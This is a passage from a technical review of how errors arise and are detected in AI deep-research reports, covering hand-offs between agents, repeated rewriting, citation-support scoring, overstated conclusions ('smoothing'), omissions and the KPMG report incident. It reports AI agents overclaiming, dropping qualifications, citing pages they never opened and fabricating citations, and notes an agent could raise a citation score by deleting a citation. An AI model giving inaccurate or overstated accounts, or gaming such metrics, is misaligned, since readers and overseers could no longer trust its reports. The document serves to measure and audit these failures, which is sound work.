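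The judge's mistakes push blame in the same direction. If the searcher introduced all of 100 errors and the judge wrongly failed 15% of sound hand-offs, the orchestrator would be blamed for 15 errors, the researcher for about 13, and the searcher for the other 72. The real false-alarm rate is unknown. The method's 76% match with human labels was measured on only 50 sentences, so the true match rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The method also chose the same supporting passages as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences, and those passages determine where the search goes next. All 50 sentences came from AI-Q, so the human check provides little evidence about the method's accuracy on the other two systems.

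### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on all 50 English questions in the benchmark. The first replaced the researchers' notes with snippets from the pages they cited. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt, telling it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
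| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| One-sentence instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Citation precision measures how relevant the citations are to their claims. The numbers after ± are standard errors, and the ranges for recall overlap heavily. If the three sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the change in recall would run from about −6 to +16 points for the snippets and from −5 to +15 for the instruction. Either repair could have raised recall a lot or slightly reduced it.

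But the results aren't independent, because each version answered the same 50 questions. If the repairs raised recall by similar amounts on most questions, the evidence for them would be much stronger than these ranges suggest. Checking this requires the standard errors of the differences, but the paper reports only separate errors for each version. The paper calls the increases substantial, but these figures don't establish that. The unmodified system scored 58.7% on the 20 questions and 64.5% on the 50, a bigger difference than either repair made.

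Tracing the errors again gives better evidence about what the instruction changed. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. Applying the published shares to the recall figures gives rough numbers of errors per 100 sentences that need citations:

| Error | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator gave no citation | 14 | 3 |
| Orchestrator used uncited material or gave too few citations | 7 | 11 |
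| Orchestrator hallucinated | 9 | 9 |
| Researcher made the error | 5 | 7 |

These estimates assume one error per failed sentence and combine blame shares from the 20 questions with recall from the 50, so small differences mean little. They suggest that the orchestrator added many citations that had been missing, though some were incomplete, and hallucinated about as often as before. Citation errors may have hidden some researcher errors earlier, which would explain the small rise in researcher errors, but the rise could easily be chance. The instruction seems to have made the reports easier to check without making their content more reliable.

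Snippets could help more with the road-deaths report, because they show the orchestrator some of the source's text. The orchestrator can see that the count covers only 24 hours if the snippet from B's page includes the footnote, but if it contains only the row with 700, the comparison will be as wrong as before.

Separate evidence supports letting writers work from the original record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Depending on the model, the chain of agents lost 19–48% of what the single agent gained from its history. When each agent could read the full record of earlier games before writing its note, the chain recovered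 70–82% of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest. The notes were still limited to 300 characters, so most of the damage came from summarising earlier summaries.

Telling the agents to record their evidence made little difference in Liu's experiment. An instruction can get an agent to pass on a citation it has, but it can't restore a fact that an earlier summary left out. Working out a game's rules is quite different from researching road deaths, so the percentages don't carry over.

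### What repeated rewriting does to a document

Errors can also enter a report after all the notes have arrived, because each rewrite is another hand-off, even when an agent revises its own draft. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator replaces its entire draft each time it revises, and MS-Agent's orchestrator edits what the reporter wrote.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much repeated edits by LLMs damage documents in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They gave a model pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, the model split a charity's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. After each pair, a program compared the content with the original, ignoring harmless changes such as 200 grams becoming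 0.2 kilograms.

After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost an average of about half the content by this measure. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about a quarter. Newer models have since replaced them. Losses were greater in longer documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% in those of about 10,000. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of six points.

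The damage was concentrated in a few edits. Drops of at least ten points in a single pair of edits accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no such drop. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, and a changed number is harder to notice than a missing paragraph. Splitting, merging or classifying material was also harder for models than making local changes to the text, which suggests that synthesis is prone to errors.

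These results are consistent with Zeng's nearly perfect hand-offs, because Zeng's agents only had to restate a short brief, while the models in this experiment had to reorganise whole documents. A research agent does both, but it rarely has to undo its own edits, so the loss of a quarter isn't an estimate of the loss in research reports. In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same three researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test with a simple set of tools, and point out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. Even in this benchmark, 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

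A rewrite can also weaken a qualification without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests hand-offs in which a summary may turn an instruction to stop into a caveat. In the road-deaths report, a summary could similarly change "these figures can't be compared" to "definitions may differ slightly".

The local test compares an agent's final text with the agent's inputs, so it can show that the orchestrator changed a number, but not which rewrite changed it. To find the rewrite, an auditor has to compare successive drafts, starting with the edits that reorganised the most text. Checking a random sample of edits could easily miss the one that introduced most of the errors.

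## Checking whether cited sources support the report

To follow an error through the hand-offs, an auditor starts with a sentence that its cited sources don't support. Finding such sentences requires checking the whole report against its sources, which is possible even without a trace of the agent's run. The share of sentences found to be supported depends heavily on the counting rules, so support rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

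### The procedure

1. Split the report into claims, each stating one thing that a reader could check.
2. Decide which claims need a citation. Facts about the world usually do, while common knowledge and recaps of the report's own content don't.
3. Find the citations that apply to each claim, which may appear in another sentence.
4. Confirm that each cited address leads to a real page and that the agent retrieved it.
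5. Run the entailment test on the claim and the cited text.

The fourth step is the easiest to automate, but error codes need some care. The checker in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* first treats most error codes and timeouts as failures, except code 403, which often means that a site blocks automated visitors. It then consults the Wayback Machine. The paper calls its count of invented addresses a lower bound, though the count may also include real pages that the Wayback Machine never archived.

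A working link doesn't show that the agent read the page. With a trace, the auditor can compare the cited URLs with the pages the agent opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) reported that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A search snippet may have contained the fact, but claims that cite unopened pages are a good place to start checking.

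### How the rules change the score

Suppose a report contains this invented paragraph:

> Country B recorded 1,000 road deaths in 2015 and 700 in 2024. The transport ministry credits lower speed limits, and most of the fall came on motorways. Seat-belt use also rose.

The first sentence cites B's 2015 page and its 2024 page. The second cites a press release that credits the speed limits but doesn't mention motorways. The third has no citation.

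| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as support | Partial support from all the cited pages together | Full support from a single page |
| Sentences without a citation | Left out | Unsupported |
| First sentence | Supported | Unsupported, because each page gives only one of the figures |
| Second sentence | Supported | Unsupported, because of the motorways |
| Third sentence | Left out | Unsupported |
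| Score | 2 of 2, or 100% | 0 of 3, or 0% |

Scoring smaller claims gives a more useful result. The paragraph makes five: the two counts, the credit given to speed limits, and the claims about motorways and seat belts. The cited pages support three of the five, or 60%, and the auditor can see that the motorway claim is the one the press release doesn't support.

A single claim, such as "Deaths fell by 30%", may need two cited pages to support it, so an auditor should test each claim against all its cited pages together. The auditor should report partial support and missing citations separately.

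*Autonomous Research Agents* describes ReportBench, which compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited statements against the web.

### Citations in an earlier sentence

Writers rarely repeat a citation in every sentence that relies on it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, deal with this in a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, first released in December 2025 and later revised. They sort claims into six types:

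| Type | Where the support is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | "B had 700 road deaths in 2024", with a link |
| B | A citation elsewhere in the same section | "That was 300 fewer than in 2015", after a sentence with links to both counts |
| C | A citation in an earlier section | "B's 700 deaths put it below its target", where an earlier section cites both numbers |
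| D | None needed, because the claim recaps the report | "The previous section compared the two countries" |
| E | None needed, because the claim is common knowledge or follows from the report itself | "Road crashes can kill people" |
| F | No source anywhere in the report | "Most drivers welcomed the new limits" |

GPT-5-mini receives the full report but extracts claims from only 20 sentences at a time. For type B and C claims, it also records the earlier sentence each claim depends on. A program copies that sentence's citations to the claim, and the model then checks the claim against the cited pages. If the model picks the wrong earlier sentence, a sound claim may fail, but a claim can still pass only if at least one of those pages supports it.

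Only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation. Han and colleagues estimate that tracing citations back raised the share they could check to about 91%. In a test on 131 claims, about 71% of the citations recovered this way were correct. Taking every citation within a fixed distance of the claim found up to 93% of the correct ones, but also many irrelevant ones. The test covered only claims that the model had already assigned to the right type, so the 91% may be too high.

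DEER's claim factuality score is the share of type A, B and C claims that their sources support. It leaves out type F claims, which also need evidence. An agent could raise its score by deleting the citation from an unsupported type A claim, which would make it type F. This would lower a separate measure of evidence coverage, so an auditor should read the two together.

DEER gives each report an "information integrity" score out of 10, which combines how well the cited sources support the report with the quality and diversity of those sources. The five deep research systems, all from 2025, scored between 5.90 and 6.97, while models without web search scored between 1.07 and 2.33. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.92 with ordinary web search but 5.96 as a deep research agent, so a more elaborate research process doesn't guarantee better citations.

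The automatic verifier probably makes these scores too low. In a sample of 100 claims, people judged that the cited source supported 82 and did not support 5. The other 13 presumably couldn't be checked. The verifier was 77% accurate, which implies about 20 mistakes on the 87 claims that people judged. Since only 5 of those claims were unsupported, at least 15 of the mistakes must have been supported claims that the verifier rejected. It was more accurate, at 88.5%, on claims that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

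### Full and partial support

In October 2025, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, introduced DeepResearch-ReportEval and used it to test four commercial systems on 100 queries. An LLM judge gave each pair of claim and source a score of 1 for full support, 0 for partial support or −1 for none. The paper reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support, from which the other shares follow:

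| System (October 2025) | Average score | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system ranks first and Gemini's last if only full support counts, but they swap places if partial support counts too. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. A high rate of partial support suggests that the agent finds relevant pages and then adds to what they contain, whereas a claim with no support may have the wrong citation or be made up.

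The judge scored each source separately, so a claim fully supported by two pages together could receive two partial scores. Its average scores for individual reports differed from human experts' by 0.29, more than the 0.13 gap between the best and worst systems. Averaging over 100 reports reduces random differences, but not a consistent bias for or against one system's style. Fan and colleagues also tuned the judge's instructions on the same 120 reports they used to measure agreement. Qwen's system wrote all 120 reports, and some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

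### Working links and unsupported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage.

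| Model (May 2026) | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links were the most reliable in the table, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims. A reader who clicked a few links and found relevant pages would overestimate how well the sources support the report.

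Onweller and colleagues also raised the limit on an agent's tool calls from 2 to 150. Factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload.

The scoring rules may partly explain why citations fail more often for agents that search more. The method tests each citation separately and counts anything absent or uncertain as a failure. If agents that search more write more sentences combining several sources, those sentences will fail even when the sources jointly support them. Longer passages with one citation at the end would have a similar effect. Rescoring the same reports with all the cited pages together could separate these causes.

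The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026) compared eight LLM judges on deliberately difficult citations. Their F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were too small to show which judge was best.

### Results from the second half of 2026

More recent results also show few invented sources but frequent errors in content. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) asked research agents to find papers on calcium binding and extract measurements from them. The five agents, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced no hallucinated citations, but the extracted data were only 39.9% accurate for Opus 4.8 and 37.1% for GPT-5.5. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers experts had selected, which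 may partly explain the low accuracy.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) examines ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by users and tests of models from the first half of 2026. Only 1–2% of the cited URLs were invented, but 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation directly after them. For many other claims, the support was on a page cited elsewhere in the answer or on one the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. More than 15–20% of claims had no support on any of these pages.

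A citation check would fail all the claims outside the 30–46%, but they need different repairs. If another retrieved page supports the claim, the agent only has to correct the citation. If no retrieved page does, the agent has to search again or remove the claim. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the full list of retrieved pages from the trace. The percentages come from everyday chatbot answers, so they may not hold for research reports.

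Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. They measured whether claims were stronger than the evidence, so the scores don't show what share of claims the sources support. A yes-or-no support check can miss this kind of overstatement.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had altered titles or other wrong details but probably referred to a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace to a source. GPTZero sells software that detects such errors, but the Financial Times reported that it had verified the false claims independently, in an article republished by Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*.

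GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the citations, because the errors are typical of language models and recur throughout the list. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) dates the investigation to 12 June 2026 and notes that the extent of AI use is unconfirmed.

The endnotes had no web addresses, so a program that only tests links would have had nothing to load. A search for the titles would have raised the alarm, because 40 of the 45 were wrong. But it wouldn't have shown which claims were false. Counting GPTZero's verdicts on support gives:

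| Citation | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Unidentifiable (12) | not judged | not judged | not judged |

An existence check would have passed the five accurate citations, though only one of them fully supported its claim. It would have flagged 11 altered citations whose claims had full support.

One of the five was a real article about UBS's use of a Microsoft AI platform. KPMG cited it for the claim that UBS uses AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance, but the article doesn't describe such agents. UBS told the Financial Times that the claim was "factually incorrect". A support check should have caught both the UBS citation and one for the Dutch telecoms company KPN that led to a page on which the "agents" were people.

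A check limited to cited claims would still have missed an error about Emirates, because the passage had no footnote. The report described the airline's Sara as a chatbot that could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot assistant that can't.

KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated some of its contents, and GPTZero had found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. An agent that repeats the UBS claim and cites KPMG passes every step of the procedure, because the address once worked and the page fully supports the sentence. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. DEER comes close, but it rates reliability by the type of site, and a major consulting firm's site might well pass.

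### Why the road-deaths report can pass

The four counts in the road-deaths report pass even the strict rule, because the agent opened the official page cited for each one, and that page gives the number.

DEER's classifier, like the prompt that Hirsch and colleagues use, could exempt the false comparison from the test as an inference. If the classifier instead traces the comparison back to the four pages, the verifier receives only the two most relevant passages from each page, each about 1,000 tokens long. On a long page, those passages could include the table row with 700 deaths but not the footnote about the 24-hour rule. The verifier would then confirm the arithmetic and pass the comparison.

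Giving the verifier the whole page would help, but the verifier could still miss the footnote's relevance, because the footnote contradicts an assumption that isn't stated in the report.

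## Finding omissions, overstatement and faulty merging

To find what merging has distorted, an auditor has to check the report's citations and also search for text that qualifies or contradicts its conclusions, sometimes on pages the report never cites.

### Eight distortions and how to check for them

The examples below are invented, like the road-deaths report itself.

| Distortion | Example | Check | What the check needs |
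|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted evidence | The agent reads a study showing that B's police miss many deaths, and leaves it out | Search for evidence against each conclusion | Every retrieved page, cited or not |
| Lost qualification | "700 deaths within 24 hours" becomes "700 deaths" | Compare the claim's dates, units and conditions with the source's | The whole cited page |
| Raised certainty | "Lower speed limits may have helped" becomes "lower speed limits cut deaths" | Compare how firmly the two are worded | The source's own wording |
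| Overgeneralisation | A finding about B's motorways becomes a finding about all B's roads | Compare the places, groups and periods covered | The source's description of what it studied |
| Hidden disagreement | Two studies disagree about speed cameras, and the report gives one result | Group the evidence by question and look for conflicting answers | All the retrieved evidence on that question |
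| Copies counted as independent | Three news sites repeat one press release, and the report claims three sources | Trace each page back to where it got the fact | Dates, wording and each page's own references |
| Unlike figures compared | The report sets 24-hour deaths against 30-day deaths | Line up the definitions and recalculate | The definition behind each figure, and a conversion factor |
| Gap filled from memory | No page gives B's population, so the model supplies a number | Look for claims that no retrieved page supports | A complete record of the retrieved text |

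An auditor who has only the report and its cited pages can check for lost qualifications, overstated certainty and overgeneralisation. To find omitted evidence or gaps the agent filled from memory, the auditor also needs the trace, because these checks require knowing everything the agent retrieved.

One mistake can fall under several headings. If the researcher's note drops the qualification "within 24 hours", the orchestrator that relies on it then compares unlike figures. Both errors are worth recording because the missing words need to be restored to the note and the comparison needs to be recalculated.

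### The checks applied to the road-deaths report

Suppose the report lists the four death counts with a citation for each and concludes that B cut road deaths faster. Four of the checks reveal no problem, because the report states the counts no more firmly than the official pages do, no two pages disagree, each count comes from its own official source, and every figure appears on a retrieved page.

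The remaining checks can all lead to the footnote. Comparing "700 deaths" with the whole of B's 2024 page shows that the report dropped the 24-hour limit. Comparing what the report and the page cover shows that the report presents a count of people who died within a day as a count of all road deaths. A search for evidence against the conclusion might find the footnote, but only if the searcher sees why a definition matters.

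Lining up the definitions is more dependable because the auditor has to write one down for every figure. The list for this report has three entries of "30 days" and one of "24 hours", and recalculating on a common basis reverses the conclusion. If B's page gave no definition, the list would have a gap, the auditor could neither confirm nor reject the comparison, and the report would have to present it as uncertain. The factor of 1.3 is new in the corrected report and needs its own source, because otherwise the correction fills a gap from memory.

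Some of this can go into an LLM judge's instructions. Under *CompareDR*'s prompt for verifying citations, the judge must preserve a claim's conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications. It may combine several passages to support a claim but may not infer missing premises. A judge that followed this rule would reject the road-deaths comparison even without seeing the footnote, because the passages wouldn't establish that the counts share a definition. It would also reject many sound comparisons whose sources don't state their definitions.

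### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues measure several of these distortions together as "smoothing". A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

Their method, SmoothScore, works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping each one's stated confidence and scope.
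2. A support agent searches every document the report cites for evidence in favour of each conclusion.
3. A skeptic agent searches the same documents for anything that qualifies, limits or contradicts it.
4. A model groups all this evidence by the aspect of the conclusion it concerns.
5. An LLM judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe.

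In one report, an agent concluded that generating images from tokens looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion. The support agent found a human evaluation in which Emu3, a token-based model, beat SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. The skeptic agent found a table in the same Emu3 paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated benchmark. An ordinary citation check could stop at the human evaluation and pass the claim, but grouping the evidence by aspect puts the two results side by side.

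Singha Roy and colleagues applied the method to seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. These are the results for the largest set, ResearcherBench:

| System (October 2026) | Average score | Material smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
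| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

The ranking is similar on the other three benchmarks, but the absolute rates are less certain. Two people scored 73 of the claims. They gave the same score on only 58% of them but were within one point of each other on 96%. When the judge found material smoothing, one of the annotators agreed 62% of the time. If that rate held for Sonnet 5, a person would confirm material smoothing in about 37% of its claims, and might find more that the judge missed.

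Gemini also cited far more documents than the GPT models, which gives a skeptic agent more chances to find a qualification. Systems that cited more documents tended to score worse. But within each system, reports with more citations scored about the same as those with fewer, so the number of documents probably doesn't explain much of Gemini's result.

Three patterns recurred in the smoothed claims. The first two, scope expansion and premature closure, correspond to overgeneralisation and raised certainty respectively. The third, unsupported composition, is a purer case of faulty merging. One report claimed that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together keep a very large model fast. Each technique can reduce costs in particular settings, but the evidence included no test of them in combination. This resembles the composition failures in short-answer tests, except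 that there is no benchmark answer to check the claim against.

Answers to comparative questions also seemed especially prone to smoothing. Asking which of two approaches is more promising presupposes a winner, and the agents dropped qualifications to justify a choice. The road-deaths question has the same form.

SmoothScore uses only the documents that the report cites. If the research agent read a contrary study but didn't cite it, the skeptic agent never receives it. An auditor with a trace could fix this by giving the skeptic agent every retrieved page.

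### Giving the writer full documents

Agents may overstate their findings partly because they read so little of their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by having both models write their reports again. In one condition, the model received the full text of the documents its first report had cited. In another, it received instructions to match its claims to the evidence. In the last, it received both.

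| Condition | Luna 5.6, average score | Luna 5.6, material smoothing | Sonnet 5, average score | Sonnet 5, material smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 1.95 | 29% | 2.54 | 61% |
| Instructions only | 1.88 | 26% | 2.23 | 44% |
| Full documents only | 1.80 | 23% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Both | 1.52 | 12% | 1.78 | 25% |

Giving the models both the documents and the instructions removed more than half of the material smoothing in each model's reports. The rewritten reports were longer than the originals and had only slightly fewer conclusions, so the models didn't improve their scores just by writing less. In one example, Sonnet or Luna originally recommended that a continually learning system protect old knowledge only with soft constraints, never by freezing it. The rewritten conclusion listed both freezing and soft constraints as workable options.

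The instructions asked for calibrated claims and the judge scored calibration, so part of the gain could come from wording that suits the judge. A separate test avoids this by using criteria that experts had written to judge the reports' overall quality. When the models revised their reports with the evidence SmoothScore had collected, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0. Revising without new material added only 0.4 and 1.1 points, respectively. The collected evidence worked at least as well as the full documents and was a fifth to a tenth as long.

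The weak effect of instructions alone fits the earlier experiment with AI-Q, where a one-sentence instruction did little about hallucinations.

### Overgeneralised summaries of science

Models also overstate findings when they summarise a single text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), cited by Singha Roy and colleagues, examined about 4,900 summaries of scientific work written by ten widely used language models. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the original texts, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as summaries written by people.

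Models did much better at reading individual papers in a more recent test. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models detailed questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two, including an incomplete total of tissue samples, and GPT-5 Nano produced seven.

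Zero errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%, or more if some answers weren't independent. The task also differs from the one Peters and Chin-Yee set. A specific question about a study's methods draws attention to its limits, while a request for a summary doesn't specify which limits to keep. An auditor may therefore get better results by asking a model "Which deaths does this figure count?" than by asking whether a summary is accurate.

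Overstatement is also common when agents do the research themselves. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) recorded 625 cases of overclaiming and 498 of omitted limitations across eight models on 100 research tasks. If each model attempted every task once, overclaiming affected 78% of the runs and omitted limitations 62%.

### One-sided and overconfident answers

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, built an audit from problems that users had noticed in AI search tools. A program splits an answer into statements and builds two tables, one marking which sources each statement cites and the other marking which sources support it. From these and a few other labels it calculates eight measures:

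| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question lacks statements for or against |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has the highest confidence rating |
| Relevant statements | The share of statements that help to answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Sources that the answer lists but never cites |
| Unsupported statements | The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports |
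| Source necessity | How many of the listed sources the answer needs |
| Citation accuracy | The share of citations whose source supports the statement |
| Citation thoroughness | How many of the possible supporting citations the answer gives |

Deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but they still gave one-sided answers to most debate questions (54.7% for GPT-5, 63.1% for YouChat and 94.8% for Copilot). Unsupported statements made up 74.6% of YouChat's total and 97.5% of Perplexity's.

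The figures for unsupported statements are probably too high. The judge checks each statement against one source at a time, so a sound comparison that needs two pages fails. About 15% of the URLs returned an error, and excluding those pages could make a statement look unsupported if its only source was behind a paywall. The judge's verdicts correlated with human labels at only 0.62 on 100 statement-source pairs.

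One-sidedness is a rough measure of hidden disagreement. An answer with 30 statements in favour and one against counts as balanced, so it can't count as overconfident, whatever its tone. The measure is also based only on the answer, so it can't show whether the sources disagreed. If every good study points the same way, a one-sided answer may be right. To show that the agent hid a disagreement, an auditor has to find the opposing evidence, which is the skeptic agent's job in SmoothScore. The one-sidedness and overconfidence measures don't apply to the road-deaths report, because its question isn't a debate question.

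### Evidence the agent never read

An agent can fairly represent everything it read and still mislead if its searches returned an unrepresentative set of documents. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes correcting for this using the probability that the agent would select each document.

As a simplified example, suppose there are 20 studies of a treatment, of which 10 favour it and 10 don't. The agent's searches give each favourable study an 80% chance of selection and each unfavourable one a 20% chance. The agent then reads about eight favourable studies and two unfavourable ones, and reports that most of the evidence is positive, which is true of the studies it read. If the auditor divides the number of studies read in each group by that group's chance of selection, the result is 10 favourable studies (8 ÷ 0.8) and 10 unfavourable ones (2 ÷ 0.2), an even split.

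The actual method also predicts the direction of each document's evidence and accounts for how likely the agent is to reach each round of searching. On questions from medical systematic reviews, its estimate was 9.2% closer to the average of all the available documents than a plain average of the documents the agent had read. Reversing the document ranking also moved its estimate 39.4% less. On runs by a public research agent, these improvements were 60.1% and 87.2%.

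An auditor can use this method only if the log includes the selection probabilities, not just the queries and pages. The method also needs a fixed pool of documents, which the open web doesn't provide. Even then, it estimates the overall direction of the evidence and doesn't identify which sentence is wrong. An agent with a balanced set of pages can still write an unbalanced report, for example by relying on early or often-repeated passages, both habits that Zhan and colleagues describe.

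Deciding which omissions matter is hard because every report leaves out most of what its author read. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) studies half-truths, claims that are correct but mislead because they leave out critical context. Its dataset of 15,000 political claims includes the evidence and apparent intended message for each. Existing fact-checking models struggled with such claims. Auditors can also use a claim's intended message to judge whether an omission matters. For example, "Country B had 700 road deaths in 2024" might leave out that the figure counts only first-day deaths. That omission misleads nobody in a report about first-day deaths, but in a comparison with 30-day counts it implies that the numbers are comparable.

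### Why a good rubric score can hide these errors

Many benchmarks grade reports with a rubric, a list of points that a good report should cover. A report can cover every point and still get some of them wrong. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tested whether rubric scores reflect such errors by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones. The original failed to score above the corrupted version in 13.2% of pairs when the rubric was written from the question alone, and in 6.1% when it was built from specific evidence. The changes were to names, dates, years and negations, so the test doesn't show whether either kind of rubric would detect an omission.

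Checking the facts can also change which system looks best. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) scored agents on 230 financial questions before and after an audit for hallucinations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led on the rubric alone, but lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. The audit counts a claim as hallucinated only if the trace doesn't support it and outside evidence refutes it, so a true count with a missing definition would pass.

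ClaimProbe (August 2026) covers more of these cases by checking a report's claims against all the evidence the agent retrieved and looking for necessary facts that the report omits. Its results show that rubric scores can stay stable while such errors remain. In the road-deaths report, such a check could identify the 24-hour rule as a necessary fact if the retrieved evidence includes B's full page and the judge detects that the comparison depends on the rule.

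A related method, ClaimWriter, changes only the component that writes the report and cuts hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. Since the searching stays the same, the improvement must come from how the writer uses the evidence. Changing one stage and observing the result gives stronger evidence that writing is a major source of error than counting errors in finished reports. Comparisons may not improve by the same factor, because a writer that stops inventing facts can still compare unlike figures.

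ADORE, the system in *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026), also restricts the writer, which can use only a stored graph of claims and evidence, with a list of admissible evidence for each section. This should make it harder for the writer to fill gaps from memory, but it can't restore a definition missing from the graph.

### What labels on finished reports can show

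*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into a taxonomy called DEFT. Five language models proposed descriptions of the failures, and the team merged these into 51 concepts and then 14 kinds of failure. Three experts labelled samples and settled their disagreements as they went. The team found no new kinds of failure when it applied the taxonomy to 36 runs by two other agents.

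DEFT groups its 14 kinds of failure under reasoning, retrieval and generation. Generation accounts for more than 39% of failures, especially unsupported content that sounds professional. Retrieval accounts for more than 32%, which leaves under 29% for reasoning. These shares can't be used to estimate how common faulty merging is, because DEFT classes insufficient integration of evidence as a retrieval failure, while an auditor following the stages of a run would place much of it under synthesis.

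DEFT's scores for individual systems also need to be converted back to error counts. DEFT turns the number of errors E on 100 tasks into a score of 100 × cos(E/100 × π/2), which falls slowly at first as E rises. Gemini 2.5 Pro's generation score of 89.80 looks nearly perfect but corresponds to 29 errors, and Kimi K2's 20.28 corresponds to 87.

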